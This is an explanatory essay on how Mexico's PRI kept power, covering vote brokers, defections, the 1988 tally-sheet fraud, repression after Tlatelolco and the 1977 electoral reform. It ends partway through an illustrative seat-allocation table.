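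In the study he presented at the Center for U.S.-Mexican Studies, Larreguy tested the same idea in ejidos and other communal lands. The party can use an electoral section's (precinct's) count to judge how well a community's leader delivered votes if the communal land fills the section, but if the boundaries don't match, his members' votes are mixed with their neighbours'. Larreguy compared the PRI's results in municipal elections between 1991 and 2010 across places where the boundaries matched more or less closely.

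A better boundary match helped the PRI only in states where it held the governorship, apparently because the party needed both the information and control of state money. In those states, a typical difference in the match (one standard deviation) went with a PRI vote share 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points higher, depending on the controls, though the smallest estimate is statistically weak. Having a PRI mayor made no difference, probably because the states controlled about four-fifths of local spending. Places whose boundaries match well may differ in other ways, such as how remote they are, but it is hard to see why those differences would help the PRI only under its own governors.

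Brokers may also have made public services worse. Under PRI governors, municipalities with one standard deviation more communal land had about 4 percent fewer schools and 3 percent fewer teachers than otherwise expected. Schools, like paved roads, also serve the party's opponents, so they are of little use to a broker.

### The teachers' union

Some brokers may work hard without anyone checking on them. The National Educational Workers' Union (SNTE), the largest union in Latin America, had thousands of members in towns and villages who knew local families. It had belonged to the PRI's popular sector, but Muñoz Armenta argues that its leaders gained political autonomy after the PAN won the presidency in 2000 and the PRI expelled Elba Esther Gordillo, the union's leader, in 2006. The union had founded its own party in 2005, but that party had no chance of winning the presidency, so the union's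 leaders made unofficial alliances with larger parties in presidential races.

In *Political Brokers* (American Journal of Political Science, 2017), Larreguy, Cesar Montiel Olea and Querubín used these changing alliances to measure the union's influence. They compared precincts where people voted in a school, which makes it easier for teachers to mobilise voters, with precincts where people voted elsewhere. Parties did better in the school precincts when the union backed them.

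But an additional polling station in the precinct did not increase the union's influence, even though it should have made the teachers' work easier to judge. The union also had no measurable effect in 2006, when its leaders backed the PAN's presidential candidate. The researchers conclude that many teachers were attached to the PRI and worked for it willingly, but would not work for a party they had never liked. Teachers may also have tried in 2006 and the parents ignored them. Either way, the union's leaders could not move votes to whichever party they chose.

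This contradicts the polling-station study less than it seems to. A taxi driver hired for one day has good reason to do as little as he can, but a teacher may care who wins or have a career that depends on it. In *Why Do Clientelist Brokers Go Rogue?*, Langston and Castro Cornejo think that researchers have exaggerated brokers' disloyalty. They find that brokers can change parties but have strong reasons to build long relationships with the politicians they work for. Those reasons must have been even stronger during the PRI's long rule, when no other party could offer a broker much.

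### Did people take the gifts and vote as they liked?

Gifts were common. Nichter and Palmer-Rubin used a survey experiment before the 2012 election to estimate that 22 percent of voters had received one from a party. Because many people would be embarrassed to admit this if asked directly, each person said only how many items on a list applied to them, not which ones. For half of the people, the list also included receiving a gift, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gave the estimate.

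Few survey respondents say a gift changed their vote or persuaded them to turn out. They may be telling the truth. According to Alianza Cívica, 79 percent of votes in 2012 were secret, and a voter alone in a booth can safely break a promise to a party. Parties must have had some other reason to keep giving gifts.

One likely reason is that they were mostly buying turnout. A broker who gives food to a woman who already prefers the PRI doesn't need to see her ballot, only to make sure she goes to the polls. Nichter and Palmer-Rubin found that gifts went most often to weak supporters of the PRI, which fits this account. The polling-station results fit it too. For every additional percentage point of turnout, the PRI gained about 0.53 points and the PAN 0.48, so nearly all the extra votes went to the parties that appear to have done the mobilising. Larreguy and colleagues think people in surveys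 understate the influence of gifts because they are ashamed of it.

Gratitude can also make people keep their promises. Research in Argentina and Paraguay suggests that brokers know their neighbours well enough to choose those who will feel obliged to return a favour. Other voters may suspect that someone is watching. If about a fifth of votes are not secret, a cautious person has some reason to worry, even if nobody looks at her own ballot. A broker could encourage this fear just by hinting that he would find out how she voted.

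The supermarket cards of 2012 offered voters a reward that didn't require checking their ballots. According to widespread reports, the PRI gave out millions of gift cards for the retailer Soriana and told voters the cards would start working if the party won. The PRI denied buying votes. Justice in Mexico reported that Soriana denied any link to the campaign and that the electoral institute requested data on people who had bought cards. The political scientist Francisco Cantú found that the cards significantly raised the PRI's vote share in PRD strongholds.

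This result is harder to explain by turnout alone, because PRD strongholds presumably had fewer PRI supporters to bring out. The cards probably changed some people's choices. A purely calculating voter would have had little reason to switch to the PRI, since her one vote would hardly affect whether the party won and her card worked. But the cards may have made people feel grateful or hope for a PRI victory.

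### Reading the evidence back

Nearly all of these measurements come from after the PRI lost the presidency in 2000. Larreguy's study of communal land goes back to 1991, but by then the party was already losing towns and states. The small precincts are also recent. The new electoral authority drew them only in 1990, with about 750 voters each.

Voters had more to fear in earlier decades. A farmer in 1965 could lose his plot or his loan, and would have struggled to find help elsewhere. Castañeda Dower and Pfutze think that the threat to a farmer's land could not also serve as a reward for the PRI's own supporters. If so, the threat worked differently from the gifts that researchers studied later, and we can learn little about its strength from evidence on those gifts.

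Brokers also had different incentives. In 2012 many sold their services to the highest bidder, while a cacique in 1965 had only one possible buyer and could not risk disappointing it. But if he controlled the polling station, he may have found it easier to satisfy the party by adding votes to the count than by finding people to cast them. Officials could not tell from the results which he had done, so the returns would also have been a less reliable guide to where the PRI's real supporters lived.

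## Why did so few politicians leave the party, and what happened to those who did?

Ambitious politicians, like the caciques below them, had only one party worth working for. A minister could serve loyally for years and still lose the presidential nomination to a colleague. He could then legally leave and run against the PRI, but only four men who did so between 1940 and 1988 drew a serious following.

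### Waiting for the next round

The economist Albert Hirschman argued that unhappy members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Langston (2002) applies these terms to the PRI in *Breaking out is Hard to Do* and argues that the party's leaders kept it together by giving politicians and the regime incentives to stay loyal to each other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister has just lost the nomination. If he stays, he has an even chance of a post worth 100 in each of the next three presidential terms. Each term of waiting takes a fifth off the value of a post, so staying is worth 50 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 98. If he runs against the party, he has a chance v of winning the presidency, worth 1,000, and loses 50 in contracts, friends and safety. He stays as long as

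1,000v − 50 < 98,

which means he needs about a 15 percent chance of winning before he will leave.

His 98 depends on the party keeping its promises. *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) explains why a dictator alone has trouble making such promises believable. If a rival disbands his followers in return for a favour, he becomes too weak to punish the dictator for breaking the deal. A rival who foresees this keeps his followers. Paying a strong rival doesn't work, because he can take the money and rebel anyway. Magaloni's solution is a party that controls access to posts and seems likely to last.

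Mexico fits this imperfectly, because the president himself controlled the main nominations. But the ban on re-election limited each president to one six-year term, so a politician whom one president disliked could hope for better treatment from the next.

The party could also keep the minister loyal by making v look tiny. Magaloni's book gives this as one reason the party pursued huge majorities. She adds that ballot stuffing alone could not have convinced powerful politicians of the party's strength. Many of them had run elections and presumably knew how much of a result was real.

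Letting other parties compete still carried a risk. In Magaloni's comparison of autocracies between 1950 and 2000, those with a single legal party lasted longer than hegemonic-party regimes like Mexico's. One likely reason is that a disappointed politician in a one-party state has no other party to run for.

### The first three defectors

| Election | Defector | Defector's official vote | Ruling party's official vote |
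|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Juan Andreu Almazán | 5.7% | 93.9% |
| 1946 | Ezequiel Padilla | 19.3% | 77.9% |
| 1952 | Miguel Henríquez Guzmán | 15.9% | 74.3% |
| 1988 | Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas | 31.1% | 50.4% |

These are the government's figures, and the one for 1940 is the hardest to believe. Almazán was a rich general who had commanded the army in the industrial north. He opposed President Lázaro Cárdenas's left-wing policies and the ruling party's choice of Ávila Camacho, and he had the support of business owners, much of the urban middle class, some unions and some fellow officers. The law then put the first voters to arrive at a polling station in charge of it, so both sides sent armed men early, and people died in gunfights in the capital. Almazán went abroad and waited for an uprising at home and help from Washington, but neither came. He returned that November, gave up his claim to the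 presidency and went back to his businesses.

Almazán's revolt helps explain why Ávila Camacho abolished the party's military sector. A new electoral law followed in 1946 and made it harder for the next defector to run for office. Until then, a hundred citizens could form a party, and a candidate could run without one. The new law allowed only registered parties to nominate candidates, and put registration under the Interior Ministry, whose head the president appointed. To register, a new party had to show 30,000 members, including at least 1,000 in each of two-thirds of the states. In 1954 Congress raised the national minimum to 75,000 and the state minimum to 2,500.

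A politician with a national following could meet the 1946 requirements for registering a party, and both Padilla and Henríquez ran with registered parties. But someone who waited to see whether the president would choose him had only months left to organise a party, and the officials who checked its membership lists worked for the president who had passed him over. The law also let the authorities appoint polling-station staff in advance, which ended the fight to arrive first and run the station but gave the government more control over the count.

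Padilla had been Ávila Camacho's foreign minister and left the party's camp when it backed Miguel Alemán. He had less support than Almazán in the army and the unions, and his Mexican Democratic Party existed mainly to support his campaign. He complained of fraud but did not call for a revolt. In the elections for deputies held the same day, opposition candidates officially won more than a quarter of the vote but only six of the 147 seats, so his supporters had little to hold them together afterwards. He entered the Senate for the PRI in 1964.

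Henríquez, another general, wanted the PRI's nomination and began campaigning before President Alemán had chosen a candidate. His supporters included army officers, peasant groups and followers of Lázaro Cárdenas who disliked Alemán's closeness to business. Loaéza (2021) describes elections in these decades as almost invariably violent and often settled outside the polling station, and gives the 1952 election as a late example. The day after the vote, police and soldiers attacked Henríquez's supporters at a rally in Mexico City. The number of dead is still disputed. The government cancelled the registration of Henríquez's party in 1954, but it did not hold the campaign against everyone who had joined it. General Marcelino García Barragán, who had been president of Henríquez's party, became defence minister in 1964.

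In all three cases the government punished the defector's organisation more harshly than its leaders. Padilla and García Barragán waited more than a decade for their posts, so leaving had clearly set back their careers. But the chance of an eventual return gave defeated politicians a reason not to take up arms. It also made leaving a little less frightening for other politicians, which may be why the party made its rebels wait.

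### Cárdenas leaves

No comparable split followed for more than thirty years. The economy grew for much of that time, and the expanding state created more posts to share out. Both the growth and the expansion had stopped by the mid-1980s, and the government was cutting spending to pay its foreign debt. *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (Cantú 2019) describes how technocrats, officials with technical training and little political experience, had begun taking the top jobs. The traditional politicians resented them and opposed their free-market policies.

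The minister in the earlier example had an even chance of a good post in each coming term. If that chance falls to one in five, staying is worth only 39, and a 9 percent chance of winning is enough to make him leave. The PRI's official vote had also fallen to a new low of 64 percent in the 1985 legislative elections, so a challenger's chances looked better.

Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, had been a PRI senator and then governor of Michoacán. In 1986 he and Porfirio Muñoz Ledo, a former president of the party, formed the Democratic Current within it. They wanted an end to austerity and an open contest for the 1988 nomination, instead of having the president choose the candidate privately. President Miguel de la Madrid refused and chose Carlos Salinas, the budget minister behind much of the austerity. De la Madrid later told the historian Enrique Krauze that he had been content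 to let the dissidents go and form another party.

By then it was too late to register a new party for 1988, so Cárdenas ran for several small parties already on the ballot. Some were satellite parties, which the PRI had long kept alive by giving them registration and seats in return for supporting its candidates. They probably expected a candidate with his surname to bring them far more votes than endorsing the PRI again would.

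The socialists took longer to join Cárdenas. According to Against the Current (1988), the Mexican Socialist Party nominated its own candidate, Heberto Castillo, in November 1987. It then tried to attract the Democratic Current by talking more about nationalism and less about socialism, but Cárdenas and Muñoz Ledo refused any socialist label. A month before the election, Castillo withdrew and endorsed Cárdenas anyway.

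### The interrupted count

On election day, 6 July, the opposition candidates signed a joint letter complaining of missing officials, inflated voter rolls and people voting more than once. That night, with 2 percent of the tally sheets counted, Salinas was losing badly in and around Mexico City, and the overall margin between him and Cárdenas was narrow. De la Madrid, who compared the news to a bucket of cold water, admits in his memoirs that he told officials to stop publishing results.

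On what Mexicans remember as the night "the system crashed", the screens at the Interior Ministry went blank, and officials blamed overloaded telephone lines. Opposition representatives then found a computer in the ministry's basement that was still receiving results.

The public count resumed on 10 July, and officials declared Salinas the winner. Manuel Clouthier of the PAN came third with 17.1 percent by Cantú's figures, which are slightly lower than Magaloni's for the two leading candidates.

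The losing candidates disagreed about what to do next. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that Cárdenas was touring the country telling supporters to "defend the vote" through legal challenges, while Clouthier insisted nobody could claim to have won and called for a national referendum. Cárdenas did not call for a revolt, although Krauze believes he could have started one. The protests faded, and on 10 September the Chamber of Deputies certified the election with 263 votes, 260 of them from the PRI.

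Unlike Padilla, Cárdenas never returned to the PRI. He helped found the PRD in 1989, lost two more presidential elections and became Mexico City's first elected mayor in 1997. He died on 28 October 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, historic Mexican politician and former presidential candidate, dies at 92*, 2026).

In 1999, eleven years after his defeat, the PRI held the kind of open contest the Democratic Current had wanted. Roberto Madrazo, the governor of Tabasco, lost this first presidential primary after a bitter campaign, but he stayed in the party and became its candidate in 2006. Langston includes 1999 in her study as a year without a split.

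### Reading the tally sheets

Cantú places much of the fraud in the country's 300 district councils, which added up the sheets from the polling stations. A 1987 reform had made it harder to expel opposition representatives from polling stations, but it also let the councils amend any station's result and gave the PRI a majority on every council. Many people assumed instead that officials in Mexico City changed the results while the screens were blank.

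In a district of Puebla, a PAN representative complained that the secretary was adding a zero to Salinas's votes as an official read them out, turning 73 into 730. Elsewhere, a member of a party backing Cárdenas reported that one polling station's certified copy showed 184 votes for the PRI, while the sheet used in the count showed 2,488. José Newman, who ran the electoral register, told Cantú that polling staff sometimes wrote the numbers lightly so others could change them later.

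To find out how common this was, Cantú photographed the more than 53,000 surviving sheets in the National Archive. He picked out 1,050 and labelled half as altered because they had crossed-out numbers, inserted digits, or changes of ink or handwriting. The other half were clean or had only harmless corrections. He used 900 to train a neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples, and kept 150 to test it. To avoid false accusations, the program marked a sheet as altered only if its estimated probability of alteration was at least twice that of no alteration.

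Over twenty rounds of training and checking, the program correctly identified 93 percent of the clean sheets and 85 percent of the altered ones. It then marked at least 30 percent of the whole archive as altered, or about 16,000 sheets. If those error rates held across the archive, correcting for them would lower the share only slightly, to about 29 percent. Cantú also ran the program on sheets from the 2015 legislative election, which had no such problems, and it marked only 5 percent as altered.

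Cantú's labels are a weaker point. He asked 200 people online and four students to pick out altered sheets. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the online group's choices scored 0.28 against his and the students' scored 0.48. He calls this substantial agreement, but the online group's score is low, which suggests that what counts as an alteration is partly a matter of judgement.

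But the vote totals support his reading. In two Puebla districts where the program marked 63 and 70 percent of the sheets as altered, officials recorded more than 100,000 votes for president but only about 50,000 for deputies, although each voter received both ballots. Random recording errors would not produce that gap. The share of altered sheets also varied by place, from under 3 percent in Mexico City to 66 percent in the state of Tlaxcala.

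### Who won?

The sheets show widespread cheating, but not who would have won without it. The program can detect that a number was changed, but it can't recover the original, and not every vote on an altered sheet was false. It also misses fraud that left no correction. In one district of Chiapas, 16 consecutive stations had sheets in the same typography, all giving every vote to Salinas. Nobody can recount the ballots because the government destroyed them in 1992.

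Salinas's official lead over Cárdenas was 19.3 points. For Cárdenas to have won, more than about 38 percent of Salinas's total would have to be false if officials only invented votes for Salinas, or more than about 19 percent if they moved votes to him from Cárdenas. Neither is impossible, given that the PRI's vote had grown more than tenfold on some tally sheets.

On the tally sheets without visible alterations, Salinas averaged 47 percent, while Cárdenas had a median of 33 percent. This suggests that Salinas could have come first without the altered sheets, but some of the apparently clean ones must involve other kinds of fraud. An opposition representative had signed only two in five of the apparently clean sheets that gave Salinas more than 90 percent.

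In contrast, an independent count put Cárdenas ahead, according to a 1989 article by Andrew Reding republished in Narco News' *Countdown to July*. The count used official sheets from the 55 percent of polling places where the opposition had managed to keep watchers, which were probably also the places where the opposition was strongest. After Cárdenas died, President Claudia Sheinbaum said he should have been recognised as president in 1988, but neither set of sheets is representative enough to prove it.

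Magaloni suggests that the PRI may have cheated to get above 50 percent of the vote, whether or not it was already ahead. The newly elected deputies had to certify the president, and with a smaller share of the vote the party would have lacked the comfortable majority it needed to do this alone. In September it had 260 votes in the 500-seat chamber, only ten more than half.

### How much the party depended on fraud

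Magaloni finds that the party turned to fraud more often after 1982, when its other methods were failing. In 1986, for instance, the PRI stole the governorship of Chihuahua from the PAN. Cantú thinks that earlier fraud was mostly meant to make the regime look strong and intimidate its opponents. In 1988 the party used the same methods in a hurried attempt to avoid losing the election.

That attempt relied on politicians who were still loyal. Altered sheets were about 17 percent more likely in states whose governors had held elected office before and so knew how to run an election. They were also more likely under the seven governors in Salinas's personal circle. Seven governors is a small sample, and their states may have differed in other ways, but the result fits a system in which a governor's next job depended on pleasing the incoming president. Alterations were also about 5 percent more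 likely where no opposition representative had signed the original sheet.

Magaloni asks why the PRI did not steal the 2000 election if fraud alone had kept it in power. By then an independent authority ran elections, and the PRI no longer had a built-in majority on the district councils. A governor could still spend money and bring out voters to help his party's candidate, but he could not have the tally sheets rewritten after the polls closed.

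## How did the government deal with protesters after 1968?

When a politician left the PRI, the party could usually wait until he wanted a post again. The students who filled the streets of Mexico City in the summer of 1968 were harder to buy off because they weren't asking for posts.

The student movement began with a street fight between two rival vocational schools, according to Mexico News Daily's *Remembering the Tlatelolco student massacre of 1968*. Riot police went to the schools the next day and beat students and teachers. When students marched in protest, the police attacked them too. By August students had shut down the National University (UNAM), the National Polytechnic Institute and many other colleges, and had sent delegates to a National Strike Council.

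The council made six demands. It wanted the government to free political prisoners, including the railway leaders Demetrio Vallejo and Valentín Campa, and to abolish the crime of "social dissolution", a vague offence used to jail dissidents. It also wanted the government to dismiss the capital's police chiefs, disband the riot police, compensate the families of the dead and injured, and identify the officials responsible. None of these demands would have removed the PRI from office, but the students insisted on negotiating in public, which ruled out the private bargains the party was used to making.

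In late August a march to the capital's main square drew several hundred thousand people, by common estimates. The Olympic Games were due to open in the city on 12 October. In September the army occupied UNAM and then the Polytechnic. On the morning of 2 October, two government envoys met student delegates for preliminary talks. That evening, soldiers surrounded a student rally in a square on the Tlatelolco housing estate, and shooting broke out.

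The government blamed student snipers. *The Dead of Tlatelolco* (Doyle, 2006) summarises an intelligence report on a clash between soldiers and the government's own snipers. The report, written a few hours after the clash, listed 100 wounded and more than a thousand people under arrest. A forensic report on 26 of the dead found that bullets had hit most of them horizontally. Doyle takes this as a sign that soldiers in the square shot them, since snipers in the flats above would have fired downwards.

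### How many died at Tlatelolco

| Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The president's spokesman, shortly after the shooting | 7 |
| The same spokesman, hours later | 20 |
| The intelligence report of 3 October | 26 |
| The newspaper *El Día* | 30 |
| The magazine *Siempre!* | 40 |
| The National Strike Council, 5 October | 150 civilians and 40 soldiers |
| John Rodda, a sports writer for *The Guardian* | 325 |
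| General José Hernández Toledo, in 1978 | None |
| Doyle's count from the archives, 2006 | 44 |

The most commonly repeated death toll is about 300. Doyle, who works at the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, used to cite that figure but now calls it meaningless without documentation. She and her colleagues spent eight months in Mexico's national archive and found 44 deaths that each appeared in more than one government record. They could name 34 of the dead, who included soldiers, a teacher, a housewife and a 15-year-old domestic servant.

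The true number may be higher than 44. The Defence Ministry clearly held papers back, because its released files contained nothing about the massacre even though a 1980 book had printed army reports of two soldiers' deaths. Some families may also have kept quiet. Agents even watched the return of one student's body to his home state of Sinaloa, and reported that his father wanted to keep it away from other students. CoVEH's *Informe Final 2024* (2024), the report of Mexico's official truth commission on 1965 to 1990, includes testimony that soldiers may have buried some victims at a military riding ground in the capital. Even so, if hundreds more people had died, more of their names would probably be known after half a century.

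### Echeverría's opening

Luis Echeverría was interior minister in 1968 and became president in December 1970. He promised a "democratic opening" and set out to win back the students and intellectuals whom the shooting had turned against the regime.

Vallejo and Campa had already left prison that summer, and Congress had repealed the crime of social dissolution. Echeverría freed most of the jailed student leaders in 1971, but some had to go straight into exile in Chile. An amnesty law followed in 1976. CoVEH counts at least a hundred political exiles, including Strike Council members in the early 1970s and guerrillas later, and treats forced exile as a grave violation of human rights.

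Federal funding for universities grew several-fold during Echeverría's term, far more than prices did, and enrollment roughly doubled. UNAM opened a new network of upper-secondary colleges in 1971, and the government founded the Metropolitan Autonomous University in 1974. Both needed teachers, and some veterans of the 1968 protests found work there. The government also created or bought several hundred companies and agencies, which hired graduates.

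The universities would probably have grown even without the protests, because Mexico's young population was rising fast and the country needed engineers and doctors. The money also did little to make students like the government. When Echeverría visited UNAM in 1975, students shouted him down, and somebody hit him on the head with a stone.

### The attack of 10 June 1971

The first large student march in the capital since 1968 took place on 10 June 1971, in support of students at the University of Nuevo León. Some of the student leaders had returned from Chile days before. The *Halcones* (Falcons), young men whom the city government paid and trained, attacked the marchers with poles and then with guns while the police stood by. The death toll is still disputed, with estimates as high as about 120.

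Echeverría promised an investigation, but the government never published any findings. The mayor and the police chief resigned within days, and both later became PRI governors.

Using men out of uniform let the government deny responsibility, and CoVEH found that officials also used this method to break up dissident unions. Apparent civilians, such as hired gunmen or members of the CTM, usually moved in before the police or the army did. In the 1970s, a faction of loyal railwaymen worked with gunmen, police and federal agents to destroy the new railway movement that Vallejo had joined after his release.

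### Who accepted and who refused

The novelist Carlos Fuentes had condemned the killings of 1968, but he supported Echeverría and blamed the 1971 attack on the president's enemies within the regime. In an open letter in 1972, the poet Gabriel Zaid urged Fuentes to make his support conditional on the promised investigation. Fuentes became ambassador to France in 1975. He resigned two years later, when the next president appointed Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, president at the time of the 1968 killings, as ambassador to Spain. Víctor Flores Olea, who had run UNAM's faculty of political science, also accepted an ambassadorship in Moscow.

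The poet Octavio Paz gave up his post as ambassador to India in protest at Tlatelolco and did not return to the diplomatic service. Heberto Castillo, an engineering professor who spent two years in prison for his part in the movement, organised a new left-wing party with Vallejo after his release. The journalist Elena Poniatowska turned down a literary prize for her book of testimonies about Tlatelolco and asked who would give a prize to the dead.

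These three suffered little for refusing. Paz edited a magazine, Poniatowska kept publishing, and Castillo was free to tour the country recruiting members. The president wanted to look tolerant, so leaving well-known critics free was useful to him even if they turned him down.

### The guerrillas

In the southern state of Guerrero, two former schoolteachers led armed movements against the government. Genaro Vázquez had helped lead the peaceful protests that brought down Governor Caballero Aburto. Lucio Cabañas fled to the hills in 1967, after police fired on a protest about a school in the town of Atoyac. Elsewhere, many guerrillas were students from the cities, who robbed banks and kidnapped or killed businessmen and officials.

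CoVEH's research arm, MEH, split into two teams. One team's report, *Fue el Estado (1965-1990)* (2024), argues that armed groups formed because the government had closed off peaceful ways for peasants, workers and students to press their claims. Vázquez and Cabañas fit that description, since both had tried legal protest first.

The army treated whole villages as guerrilla supporters. In 1972 it bombed Corrales Río Chiquito, near Atoyac, while hunting Cabañas's Party of the Poor. Several dozen families fled, and the settlement ceased to exist. Portside's *Fifty Years of Silence* (2024) dates some of the best-known abuses to 1974, including the disappearance of Rosendo Radilla, a community activist, and the killing of Cabañas.

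Soldiers also threw prisoners into the sea from aircraft. CoVEH's first team, which studied guerrillas, students and unions, divides these "death flights" into two periods. From 1971 to 1974, according to villagers and survivors, soldiers tied up prisoners who had no more information to give, put them in maize sacks and dropped them from helicopters. From late 1974 the army mainly used aeroplanes from an air base near Acapulco. A military case file lists 34 flights and contains testimony from 17 former soldiers who served at the base.

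In the cities, federal agents and soldiers seized suspects without admitting that they held them. In 1971 they did this to 19 members of the Revolutionary Action Movement. They tortured its members for names and used what they learned to make more arrests, and they repeated this method against other groups. A 1978 operation against the People's Union led to 21 arbitrary arrests, two killings and at least four cases of violence against children. CoVEH also concludes that the security forces used sexual violence systematically.

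### Did the offers come first?

Greene describes repression under parties like the PRI as a last resort when co-optation fails. He borrows the phrase "two carrots, then a stick" from the political scientist Judith Hellman.

Rubén Jaramillo, a peasant leader from Morelos, accepted amnesties from two presidents, in 1944 and 1958, but went on organising peasants to claim land. In 1962 soldiers took him, his pregnant wife and three stepsons from their home and shot them.

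The student movement is an exception to the pattern of offering rewards before using force. Police beat students before they had made any demands, the first serious talks took place on the day of the massacre, and the embassy posts and university money came afterwards. In 1971 the government was freeing student leaders in the same months that the Halcones were training to attack marchers. In Guerrero, the government built roads and clinics and bought coffee, but mostly after the fighting had begun. In 1974 the PRI's candidate for governor went into the hills to negotiate with the guerrilla leader Lucio Cabañas, who took him hostage.

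How harshly the government treated its critics seems to have depended a good deal on their class and where they lived. The safest were both famous and unarmed. A writer in the capital who rejected the government lost an ambassadorship at most, whereas an unarmed farmer near Atoyac could lose his home or his life. But living in the capital did not protect the students at Tlatelolco, and coming from an educated family did not protect the young people who joined urban guerrilla groups.

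MEH describes a counter-insurgency policy that the centre designed but left governors, police forces and army commanders wide freedom to apply. Each of them decided who counted as a communist, so the treatment of protesters did not follow a single plan. A peasant may have fared worse than a professor because Echeverría wanted it that way, or because the peasant faced a local commander whom no newspaper was watching.

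### What the commission counted

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CNDH, 2001 | Grave violations, mainly disappearances, in the 1970s and 1980s | 275 cases |
| Guerrero's truth commission | Grave violations in that state | More than 500 cases |
| CNDH, 2023 | People it formally recognised as victims | 814 |
| MEH, 2024 | Victims in eleven groups, such as peasants, journalists and refugees | 8,593 |

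These numbers can't be added together because they overlap and count different things. MEH's total leaves out guerrillas, students and trade unionists, whom the other team studied. The victims MEH counted suffered 11,743 violations, ranging from arbitrary arrest to murder, and at least 385 of them died in 46 massacres. MEH separately estimates that 123,034 people had to leave their homes, including about 20,000 Chinantec people whom the army moved to make way for a dam in Oaxaca. The National Security Archive's *truth commission documents 25 years state violence during mexican dirty war* (2024) reports that the investigators held 591 people and 59 state institutions responsible.

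CoVEH, which government officials ran, complained that the second team had gone beyond its task by including cases from after 1990 and abuses with no clear link to counter-insurgency. One massacre that MEH lists took place in 1989, when municipal police fired into the crowd at a punk concert outside Mexico City. MEH replies that years of impunity had taught the police to treat any troublesome group this way, and that the same units often attacked both guerrillas and other people. That may be right, but the number of people the PRI's governments attacked for opposing them is probably smaller than the total for all abuses by the police and army.

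### How mild was the dictatorship?

The historians Paul Gillingham and Benjamin Smith titled their 2014 book on Mexico between 1938 and 1968 *Dictablanda*, a Spanish pun meaning "soft dictatorship". The word suggests a mild regime, but they do not deny that it killed people. In their account, the government had too little money and too few soldiers to rule by force alone, so it had to bargain. Historians of the countryside, such as Tanalís Padilla, who has written about Jaramillo's movement, think this account is based too much on life in the cities. They argue that violence in the villages was a regular part of how the party governed.

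Comparison with other countries supports the milder view. Argentina's truth commission listed nearly 9,000 people who disappeared under the military government of 1976 to 1983, when Argentina had less than half of Mexico's population. Greene also compares Freedom House civil liberties scores, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). Authoritarian regimes with a dominant party, such as Mexico's, average 3.7, while one-party regimes average 5.4. But those scores begin only in 1972 and depend on what outsiders knew at the time, and Mexico's government hid its abuses well.

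A low death toll is also a poor measure of how much the regime depended on violence. Bombing one village could frighten many others, just as denying funds to a few towns could keep the rest voting for the PRI. Gillingham and Smith are probably right that most Mexicans dealt with the state mainly through bargaining, but in places like Atoyac, people bargained knowing that soldiers might come if the talks failed.

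The killing continued after the party opened Congress to more of its opponents in the late 1970s. MEH documents the killing, between 1976 and 1989, of at least 25 members of COCEI, a left-wing coalition of workers, peasants and students in the Oaxacan town of Juchitán.

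## Why did the party let opponents into Congress in 1977?

In July 1976 José López Portillo of the PRI won the presidency with every valid vote, because he was the only candidate legally on the ballot. The PAN had begun to doubt whether it should contest elections it could not win, and its divided convention failed to choose a candidate. Two small parties endorsed López Portillo. The Communist Party ran the railway union leader Valentín Campa, but the party was not registered, so votes for him did not count.

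The PRI liked huge majorities because they discouraged rivals, but winning the presidency unopposed in 1976 did not prove the party's strength. It also resembled the elections of Porfirio Díaz, against whom the party's founders had rebelled. In 1977, López Portillo's government set aside a quarter of the seats in the lower house for other parties.

### Parties that depended on the PRI

The two parties that endorsed López Portillo were satellites of the PRI, which paid them for their support. Vicente Lombardo Toledano, the first head of the CTM, had founded the Popular Socialist Party (PPS) in 1948. Retired generals who disliked the corruption of President Alemán's government formed the Authentic Party of the Mexican Revolution (PARM) a few years later. The Socialist Workers' Party (PST), which registered in 1978 and later renamed itself the Party of the Cardenista Front for National Reconstruction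 (PFCRN), became a third satellite.

Registration was the most basic reward for cooperative parties, because the Interior Ministry could cancel it. They could also receive seats in Congress. In 1975 the PPS's candidate for governor of the western state of Nayarit claimed to have won, but the party's national leader, Jorge Cruickshank, accepted the official result, a PRI victory. Cruickshank entered the Senate the next year with the PRI's backing, and the candidate left the PPS.

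In return, the satellites endorsed the PRI's presidential candidates and supported the government on the commission that ran federal elections. *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System* explains that under a 1973 law the commission had seven votes, three held by the government and one by each of the four registered parties. The government and the PRI together always had four, so the satellites could not change a decision. But they could turn a four-to-three vote into six to one, which looked like broad agreement.

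The satellite parties' votes on the commission became more valuable when the government admitted three new parties. The government gave the commission's secretary a vote, which raised its own side to five. But the six parties other than the PRI could then have outvoted that side six to five if the satellites had joined the rest.

The PRI gave up very little by letting opponents into Congress. A few deputies could not block a law, and their presence let the government claim that Mexico had an opposition on both left and right.

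### The rules of 1963 and 1977

The PRI had already tried giving seats to parties that could not win districts. Under a 1963 rule, a party with 2.5 percent of the national vote received five deputies, plus one more for each additional half point, up to 20. Only the PAN reached 2.5 percent. The government broke its own law to seat deputies from the PPS and the PARM. In 1972 it lowered the threshold to 1.5 percent and raised the maximum to 25.

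The reform of 1977 went further:

- The Chamber of Deputies grew to 400 members. Voters chose 300 in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes won. The other 100 went to minority parties by proportional representation, which gives parties seats in line with their share of the vote. A party that won 60 or more districts could not have any of the 100.
- A new party could contest an election with "conditional" registration, which became permanent if it won 1.5 percent of the national vote. It could lose this registration by missing the threshold in three later elections.
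- Registered parties received a little free radio and television time each month, and the constitution now promised them some public support.

The ordinary route to registration still required a party to prove it had 65,000 members. Conditional registration let the Communists register without giving the Interior Ministry a list of their members. Few people on the far left would have wanted to hand over such a list while the ministry's agents were hunting guerrillas. The Communists registered in May 1978, along with the PST and the conservative Mexican Democratic Party.

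The vote shares in the following example are invented, but the opposition wins four districts, as it did in 1979. The example treats the whole country as one constituency for the 100 seats.

| Party | Votes | District seats | Proportional seats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRI | 70% | 296 | 0 | 296 |
| Main opposition party | 12% | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Communists | 6% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| First satellite | 5% | 0 | 17 | 17 |
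| Second satellite | 4% | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Small conservative party | 3% | 0 | 10 | 10 |

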